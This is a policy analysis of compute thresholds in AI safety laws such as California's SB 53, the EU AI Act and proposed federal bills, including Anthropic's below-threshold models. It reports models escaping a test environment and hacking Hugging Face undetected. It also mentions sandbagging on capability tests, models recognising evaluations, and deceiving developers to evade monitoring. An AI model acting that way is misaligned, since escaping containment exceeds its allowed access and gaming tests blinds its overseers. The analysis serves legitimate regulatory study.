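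The Californian act also narrows the gap by requiring Anthropic to have a safety framework if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations. But in the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework has to cover only the company's frontier models. For a new Claude model below the line, the act doesn't require a transparency report at release, a summary of the risks from using the model internally, or a report if something goes badly wrong. Anthropic has published system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, for several of its recent models anyway, but it could stop doing so for a below-threshold model without breaking the act.

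### Better algorithms or more reinforcement learning

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, repeated the disclosure on the same day in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed an industry-wide limit on a model's loss, or prediction error, after pre-training. Kaplan argued that such a limit would miss what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

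| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Three generations of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had practically identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

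These figures support only part of McCandlish's explanation. They show that the improvement came after pre-training, but they don't show that it took little compute, because loss doesn't reflect the operations used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's guess that o1 took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o suggests that the early gains took little extra compute. But these models all date from 2024 and 2025, when reasoning training was new, and developers have since put much more compute into it.

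Distillation could also explain low totals, since the American laws do not add a teacher model's training compute to its student's. Neither McCandlish's explanation nor Kaplan's figures show whether Anthropic used a much larger model to teach the ones it released. If it did, a second company without such a teacher might not be able to train similar models below the line.

### Conflicting estimates of frontier training compute

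Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at a much higher figure, roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks objected that a lower threshold would raise costs for smaller developers, and his high figure helped his case by making 10^25 look a hundred times too low.

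It seems more likely that Sacks was using a round number, or that his figure and McCandlish's count different things, than that both are right about different companies. For both to be right, Anthropic would have to match a model trained with 10^27 operations using fewer than 10^26, so its methods would have to be more than ten times as efficient. At the usual estimate of a threefold gain per year, that is a lead of over two years, which would be surprising in an industry where methods spread quickly. McCandlish does believe that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he said Anthropic cannot see their data.

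Epoch AI's speculative estimates for 2025 already varied almost as much. By these estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than a seventh of the compute of xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher. Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. Until then, each major OpenAI model had taken more than the last. GPT-4.5's low loss in Kaplan's comparison is consistent with an unusually large pre-training run.

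By the summer of 2025, there were signs that the model with the most training compute need not be the most capable. McCandlish's complaint that outsiders overestimate training compute also fits a known weakness of estimates based on test scores, which overstate the compute used by efficient developers.

Forecasts of how many models the laws would cover were made before this became clear. In 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They extrapolated from past growth in training compute and expected each year to add more models than the year before. If one of the leading developers keeps most of its releases under 10^26, the number above that line could well be near the bottom of the range. The forecast for 10^25 is more likely to hold, because a Claude model between the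 two thresholds still counts toward it.

Two years remain, and other companies may scale up enough for the higher forecast to come true. Even then, the number of models above the line would be a poor measure of the law's coverage, because a law could cover a hundred models above 10^26 and still miss several of the most capable ones.

### The Hugging Face incident and the scope of California's law

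In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, in an isolated computing environment. Branch (2026) recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI had deliberately run the models without their safeguards. The models got out of the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and days passed before anyone noticed. OpenAI made the incident public, but California's SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

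People have given different reasons why California's AI safety act didn't cover the hack. McCandlish blamed the act's reliance on a compute threshold of 10^26. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the act's reporting threshold, which could equally mean a threshold for harm or for compute. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) points to harm, because the act sets a high bar for the incidents that developers must report.

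The text of the act supports both explanations. The act requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", and every kind it lists must involve a frontier model. If all of OpenAI's models in the test had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, nothing they did could have qualified. McCandlish may be right about this, but OpenAI's totals are not public and he does not have them.

On the known facts, the harm test would probably have excluded the incident anyway. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The act lists cyberattacks that an AI carries out without human supervision among the possible causes, but a break-in of this size falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

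The remaining kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one has to be hurt, but the deception has to occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, and arguably not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so a state lawyer might have tried this clause. The lawyer would have needed evidence of deception and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold might have decided the matter here.

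Some of the models were unreleased, but that mattered less. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident came from internal use, so legislators clearly meant to include models that only the company's staff can use. Sol was in any case publicly available around the time of the incident, as users' comments in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1* show. A prototype still in training is a harder case, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that a model which escapes at 7 × 10^25 is not yet a frontier model, even if the company plans to train it much further.

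*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to make the act cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A serious incident would be one in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured, but only if the attacking model counted as a frontier model.

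California's own plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also concentrates on the harm test. The Government Operations Agency published it on 16 November (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. That would remove the obstacle CalMatters describes. But if the Hugging Face models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would still not have had to report anything unless the legislature also changed the definition of a frontier model.

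More cases of this kind are likely. The state's press release on the plan, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Other laws can still apply to a company that falls outside SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

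The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the American state laws may be poorly equipped for such incidents, and that the EU's reporting duty also has important limits. It wants regulators to interpret that duty in light of its purpose, so that similar incidents don't go unreported. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not be enough to guarantee that the authorities learn of the next incident.

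### What California's legislators foresaw

The legislators knew that their act would not cover some dangerous models. An earlier version of the bill covered certain foundation models below the compute threshold. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of these models among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

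The act's findings show that lawmakers thought models behind the frontier might one day be dangerous too, but wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening small companies. This tradeoff made sense if the models below the line were also the weaker ones. Lawmakers did not mention that a large company might advance the frontier with a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and by McCandlish's account Anthropic did so within a year.

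### Whether the law kept these models small

Anthropic's disclosure confirms that very capable models can fall below a legal compute threshold. Critics of these thresholds might see this as the outcome they predicted, but confirming that the threshold caused it would require some evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have trained larger models.

The dates do not rule that out. Governor Newsom signed California's act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new state laws. Anthropic probably planned its early 2026 models before the act became law, but it could have planned the later ones with the act in mind. Companies began changing how they train models before the act, however. OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024 with almost no change in pre-training loss, when the only American duty for models trained with more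 than 10^26 operations was to report to the federal government under President Biden's order.

The size of the models is more informative. A company that wanted only to escape the state laws would stop just short of 10^26 operations, because using even less compute would reduce capability without removing any more duties. Kaplan said that many of the 2026 models were far below the threshold. The evidence is weaker because he didn't name them, and some are presumably small, cheap models that Anthropic would have made under any law.

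Staying below 10^26 operations to avoid California's law would also have made little sense for Anthropic. Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations still fall under Europe's heavier duties, so the company would have given up capability only to avoid California's lighter ones, and it publishes system cards anyway. Under the assumptions used earlier for a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations, stopping at 10^26 would be worthwhile only if California's duties cost at least about $27 million.

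Ordinary business reasons can explain a smaller training run. Customers increasingly pick smaller models for tasks that don't need the best one because they cost less to use, a shift the *Wall Street Journal* has reported. A smaller run also frees chips for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. These reasons would apply equally if there were no legal threshold.

Anthropic's support for a lower threshold also suggests that it did not keep its models small to avoid regulation. When it backed SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and it now recommends a threshold that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company that had avoided regulation on purpose would be unlikely to reveal that it had succeeded and then ask legislators to undo the benefit. Anthropic may still be acting in its own interest, since it already does much of what the rules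 require and wider coverage might burden its competitors more. But if compliance is that easy for Anthropic, it had little reason to avoid the rules.

Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training loss alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that badly designed rewards might then teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. His warning resembles the critics' argument, but it concerns a hard limit on a measure that excludes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts compute from both stages, so moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning does not lower the legal total.

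Nothing published shows that Anthropic cut back a planned run because of the law. An internal plan that listed the threshold as a reason for a smaller run, or an employee's account of such a plan, would be better evidence. Without it, the state laws most likely had almost no effect on the size of these models. This may not be true of a law with expensive duties, or of a smaller company just below the threshold.

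### How a gap opens when nobody is avoiding the rule

Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, then the best-known leading model. Anyone who expected each generation to take several times more compute than the last could assume that the next one or two would cross the threshold. It would then cover frontier models without any test of capability.

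Suppose instead that a developer trains one model a year and uses 8 × 10^25 operations each time, because it has better uses for its other chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the second model is as capable as one that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations with the first year's methods, and the third is as capable as one that would have taken 7.2 × 10^26. The developer, which may never have read the statute, has improved its models as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have, but each model's legal total is still 20% below the threshold.

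This developer would fall behind if competitors had equally good methods and kept enlarging their runs. But it can stay at the frontier if its methods are better, or if competitors also find that they gain more from using their chips for experiments and reinforcement learning than for a larger run. A less efficient competitor might then have to report to the state on a weaker model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though the stronger model requires no report.

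California's officials could point out such a mismatch in their first yearly review of the act's definitions, due by 1 January 2027. According to Wiblin, a law passed in the ordinary way next year would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency kept tripling each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take about 3 × 10^25 by then.

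## How the legal trigger could be redesigned

A legislature that wants to cover capable models trained with little compute can lower the compute threshold once, let it fall every year, test what models can do, or regulate whole companies whatever the size of their models. This section compares these options by whether they cover dangerous models that the present thresholds miss, what new incentives they would give developers, and whether a regulator can apply them before any harm occurs.

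The proposals below differ mostly in whom they cover. There is less disagreement about what the rules should require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international legislation up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that four measures for frontier developers recur.

### Lowering the number to 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. It would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every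 six months and have an outside evaluator review it.

The lower threshold would cover many models that the American laws now miss. They include GPT-5, if Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations is about right, and probably some of the Claude models that McCandlish described. The lower threshold would still miss Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates were trained with between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would cover all three, but after another year of threefold efficiency gains, a developer could match them with less than half that much compute.

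Anthropic's framework partly closes this gap for large companies. In its six-monthly report, a covered developer would have to describe the relevant abilities of all the models it offers to customers, including those below 10^25. A company with one model above that threshold could therefore not omit a dangerous smaller one.

A lower threshold is also harder for a large developer to avoid. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations falls outside the state laws without changing its plans. To get below a threshold of 10^25, it would have to cut the run by seven-eighths. That would leave it about $67 million worse off at 2024 prices, by the earlier formula for the net loss from stopping at a threshold. The incentive to stop short would move to developers planning runs slightly above 10^25, but many of them would be too small to meet Anthropic's revenue or spending test anyway.

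A regulator could apply a threshold ten times lower just as early as the current one, because developers would still know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training. But the cut would offset only about two years of progress at the usual threefold yearly gain.

David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser who put leading models at 10^27 operations, attacked the threshold in October, after a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he added, according to EconoTimes, that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

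Sacks has a point about any rule based on compute alone. A training run of 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices, and more start-ups will be able to afford one as computation gets cheaper. The EU's threshold is open to this objection because it doesn't take the developer's size into account.

The revenue and spending test in Anthropic's framework addresses Sacks's objection. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), reads the framework as applying only to the largest developers. A start-up that spends $50 million a year and has little revenue would be exempt however many models it trained above 10^25. Sacks was criticising the draft bill, not the framework, but CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. If the bill keeps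 the size test, his objection is weak. More companies will earn $500 million a year from AI as the market grows, but even $5 million in compliance costs would be only 1% of that revenue.

### A threshold that falls every year

Instead of choosing a new number every few years, a legislature could write the reductions into the law. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors raised the idea of adjusting a compute threshold in this way in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal from 2023. If the threshold starts at 10^26 and falls by the usual estimate of efficiency gains, a factor of three a year, then after t years it is

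T(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

The table also gives the price of a training run at the threshold, calculated from Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices on the assumption that the cost of computation halves every two years.

| Years after the start | Threshold, in FLOP | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $0.9 million |
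| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $50,000 |

If methods did improve threefold each year, as the schedule assumes, the threshold would always correspond to the same level of ability. A developer could no longer avoid the law by waiting for ordinary progress. To keep a model of that ability below the threshold, it would have to improve its methods faster than that. Developers would still have an incentive to find more efficient methods, but only those well ahead of the trend would gain an exemption by doing so.

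The schedule depends on how fast efficiency grows, which nobody knows well. If it grows tenfold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations takes 10^24 after two years, while the threshold is still at 1.1 × 10^25. Developers can then reproduce the capability with about a tenth of the regulated amount. If efficiency grows by only 1.6 times a year, the same capability still takes 3.9 × 10^25 operations after two years. The law would then also cover models trained with less than a third of that amount, which would be weaker than any it was written for.

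Even if the threshold falls at the right rate, the law would apply to smaller and smaller developers. After five years it would cover a training run costing about $50,000, which many university laboratories could pay for. The legislature could exempt them with a size test like Anthropic's, but that would also exempt many of the developers that a falling threshold is meant to cover.

A law may also not need to keep regulating the same level of ability forever. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a 2026 model can find, the threshold could fall more slowly than efficiency improves, or even rise. Biological defences take longer to build, but a single schedule would set the same threshold for cyber and biological risks.

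The law would also have to say how a lowered threshold applies to models trained before the change. If the developer still runs such a model on its own servers, a regulator can require the developer to start testing and reporting. New duties come too late to control who has the model's parameters if the developer has published them.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures danger more directly than training compute does. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can already use such a test when it designates a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's test scores, size, training data, types of input and output, and number of users. The act presumes that a model has a high impact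 on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but not until six months after the designation.

This is the only power in the laws now in force that clearly covers a capable model with a low compute count. The Commission does not appear to have used it on a model below the threshold so far. It may also have to find out about such a model some other way, because a provider below the threshold has no duty to notify it.

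A bill from US Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Act, would go further and make capability the main test for whether the law covers a model or a system that combines several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Because it includes combined systems, the bill could cover a general agent that operates a specialised biological tool. The federal government would get access to the models for testing, but it could not block their release or compel developers to fix any problems it found.

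A capability test largely removes the incentive that critics of compute thresholds complain about. Developers of equally capable models have the same legal duties, so a developer that halves its training compute without reducing the model's abilities doesn't escape any of them. But developers now have a reason to make their models score just below the test's threshold.

How damaging that would be depends on what the test measures. A developer with a low score on a general capability index would lose sales, because customers use such scores to choose a model. It would lose almost no sales over a low score on a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, since very few legitimate customers need that help. A developer might respond to such a test by removing dangerous material from the training data, which is what a regulator would want. Or it might train the model to do badly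 on questions that look like the test, leaving most of the ability intact for anyone who can get past the training.

Models can complicate test results even when their developers don't try to. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan pointed out in December that models are getting better at recognising evaluations, IT之家 reports, which makes good scores on tests of behaviour harder to interpret.

Measurement error is a problem too. Suppose the law used Epoch AI's capability index and set the threshold at 150. GPT-5, with a score of 150, would be at the threshold, and Kimi K2.5, with 148, would be just below it. But the uncertainty range is 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 145 to 155 for Kimi, so the difference between their scores means little. A developer whose model scored 151 would have good grounds to dispute the result. Training compute would be less open to dispute because a developer can calculate it from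 its own records.

Kaplan proposes using several measures at once. Besides capability scores, he would use direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and independent auditors inside the companies. He would also make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Developers would find it harder to manipulate all of these than a single score, but regulators would have more work and would have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

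The most serious weakness of a capability test is that it cannot be run until a model exists. Testing at intervals during training would help, but the law would still need another rule to determine who must test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out while the company was evaluating them, so a law that began to apply only after the evaluation would have come too late.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that companies assess the risks of advanced models before training them or deploying them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The trigger for an assessment before training has to be something already known, such as planned compute, a forecast of the model's abilities or the company's size.

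### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper on entity-based regulation, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to developers whose yearly spending on AI research and development is above some large amount. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how well it protects its models and what it does with them before release. The law would cover the whole of any company above the spending threshold, whether its best model took 10^27 or 10^25 operations to train.

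The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in many start-ups, has argued for using a revenue test instead of a compute threshold. Revenue is easy to check, and the test would spare young companies. But revenue is a weaker sign than spending that a company is building a dangerous model, because a company can spend heavily on research before it sells anything.

Most current laws and bills use a size test in addition to a compute threshold, and not instead of one.

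| Law or proposal | Size test | Compute threshold, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, "large" developers | More than $500 million in revenue last year | 10^26 |
| Anthropic's 2026 framework | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | 10^25 |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 10^26 |
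| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | 10^26 |

The two FRONTIER Act tests come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and have an outside firm audit their compliance every year. Very large developers would also need assessments by government-licensed organisations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

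Congressman Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says that tying coverage to research spending limits it to a handful of companies and excludes start-ups (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Obernolte's office). The spending test does have that effect, but the bill applies it only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 would not be a frontier developer. The bill therefore misses efficient large companies, as the state laws do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would close this gap.

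Whether the trigger joins its tests with "and" or "or" also matters. Suppose a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations, spent $4 billion on AI over three years and earned $40 million. Anthropic's framework would cover it because it spends more than $1 billion a year, but it would fall just short of the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for large developers. A company that spends $400 million a year and earns $100 million would be large under the FRONTIER Act but exempt under Anthropic's framework.

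Proposals differ on how large a company must be before the rules apply to it. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave annual revenue of around $100 million as an example, a fifth of the amount Anthropic now recommends. A draft of another federal bill, the Great American AI Act, adds a revenue test to the definition of a frontier developer itself, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that definition, small companies might escape even the basic duties that California imposes on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

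A company-based rule gives large developers no reason to shrink a particular model, since the duties do not depend on any one training run. They might try to reorganise instead. The American laws and bills count the combined revenue of companies under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the duties simply by splitting itself in two. It is harder to stop a large company from paying an independent start-up to train a model and then licensing the result. A company that sells many products would also have to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI, which is as open to argument as what counts as training compute.

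How early such a rule applies depends on what it measures. Research spending is visible before a company finishes a model, so a regulator can act in time. Revenue usually arrives after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, would require covered companies to be able to shut a model down. As thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill as drafted measured a model's past revenue, so a new model would start out exempt. Measuring the whole company's revenue instead would solve this for all but new companies.

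A trigger based on user numbers has a similar delay. Ball has also drafted a statute with a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over the previous twelve months. If a new company's product had 50 million users from the day it came out, the average would take six months to reach 25 million.

The main weakness of every size test is that it can miss small, capable companies. A company could pay for several training runs like DeepSeek-V3's, at under $6 million each, and stay far below all the spending tests in the table, although research and experiments would add a lot to the cost. Revenue is an especially poor guide to risk when a developer gives its model away, because other companies can run the model and charge for it, and the developer may earn almost nothing from it.

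### Who can change the number

Somebody has to keep any numerical threshold up to date, and the main laws and bills give that job to different people.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Still 10^25, under review |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department | Still 10^26, first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
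| FRONTIER Act | A new official in the Commerce Department, but only to raise it | Bill, 10^26 |
| Federal bill from 2025 | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Bill, 10^26 |

The EU's procedure for changing its threshold is the quickest of those in force. The Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Parliament and the Council can veto, normally within three months. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, and says that the threshold should reflect the state of the art. Under that wording, the Commission could raise the threshold if the largest training runs keep growing, so that it still covers only the leading models, but should lower it if the concern is how little compute a dangerous ability now takes.

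California's procedure is slower because each change has to go through the legislature. That protects companies from sudden changes and gives their opponents and allies a chance to argue. The 2025 federal bill is similar in that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

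The FRONTIER Act requires the official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the others, and to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only lets the official "increase" it. The review every two years is limited to whether an increase is justified, and any change would take at least 180 days to come into force. An official who found in 2028 that models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations posed catastrophic risks could not lower the threshold to cover them, but could publish the finding and ask Congress for a new law.

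The first critic of the bill whom thezvi came across worried that a regulator could move the thresholds and so threaten freely published models. The bill largely prevents this for the compute threshold, because the official can only change it to cover fewer models. But this also means that only Congress can lower the threshold if efficiency gains make it possible to train equally capable models with less compute.

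Anthropic's proposals have become much less flexible on this point. In its June framework, the company said that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. As Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft bill that leaked in October would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override the state laws, so only Congress could tighten the rules. A fixed threshold of 10^25 in such a law could be out of date within a couple of years.

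In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says that rulemaking powers are very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost absent from Anthropic's draft, which he thinks makes the draft weaker. But he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit a regulator's discretion if they did not trust the president to use it fairly, since an administration could use it against a company it disliked.

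In comments on a draft of California's expert report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends assigning updates to a capable body and giving it the information and expertise it needs. It also suggests regular reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose. That clause could help an official decide whether progress calls for a higher or lower threshold. To prevent abuse, a legislature could also set a floor of, say, 3 × 10^24 operations, below which the official could not lower the threshold without a new law.

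Getting enough information may be the hardest part. Developers don't have to report compute or test results for models below the threshold, so the official would know least about the models that might justify lowering it. McCandlish's disclosure was voluntary. Without it, California's department might have begun its first review unaware that the act didn't cover most of a leading company's new models.

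### Compute as the first of several tests

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a threshold set now to identify which future models will be dangerous. Her evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, did better than Falcon 180B, which had 22 times as many parameters and was released less than a year earlier.

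The difference in training compute is smaller than the difference in model size, because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as many. That is still a large gain in a short time, and models like Kimi K2.5 have since strengthened Hooker's argument.

Hooker leaves room for governments to use compute. She suggests that a threshold could adjust automatically, for instance by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and that regulators could combine compute with other measures in an index of risk.

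A rule that covered a set percentage of models, those trained with the most compute, would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But like a fixed threshold, it could miss a leading model trained efficiently with less compute. As the largest training runs grew, the rule would also stop covering models as capable as ones it had once covered, just as more developers became able to build them. A developer would not know in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors trained. To calculate the percentage, the regulator would need compute figures from every developer, including those that now keep them secret.

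An index that combines compute and ability makes more sense for capable models trained with little compute, since a high ability score can offset the low compute. Somebody would have to decide how much weight each measure gets. If compute counted for half of the total, a model trained with a tenth of the usual compute would need a much higher ability score before the law applied, so efficient training would still help some capable models avoid the law.

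A law can avoid this problem by applying the measures one after another, with compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute's crudeness as a measure of risk then matters little, provided that the first stage covers many models and imposes only light requirements.

Such a design would also weaken the incentive to build smaller models. Suppose a developer that crossed 10^25 operations only had to notify the government and run a standard set of tests, at a cost of $100,000. By the earlier formula and prices, only developers who had planned to exceed the threshold by up to about 17% would gain by stopping there. If the duty cost $1 million, that margin would be nearly 60%. The expensive duties, such as outside audits and strict security, would depend on the test results, so a developer could not avoid them by training more efficiently.

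A company that spends heavily on research could enter the first stage because of that spending, even if all of its models were below the compute threshold. This would have brought in most of Anthropic's 2026 models without changing the threshold. Spending and planned compute are known before training, so they can trigger early precautions that a capability test cannot.

The EU's law comes closest to this arrangement because the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. But its expensive duties apply once a model reaches the threshold, rather than after a test, and a provider that wants them lifted has to make its case to the Commission.

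None of these combinations deals well with a small developer that trains below the threshold and then publishes the parameters. Its spending and revenue are low, and a regulator may learn of the model on the day everyone else does. Government testers can examine it then, and the Commission could designate it, but by then people have copies. A law could require notice a few weeks before anyone publishes a model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations, which would give testers a chance to examine models like Kimi K2.5 first. A developer in a country without such a rule could still publish its model without notice.
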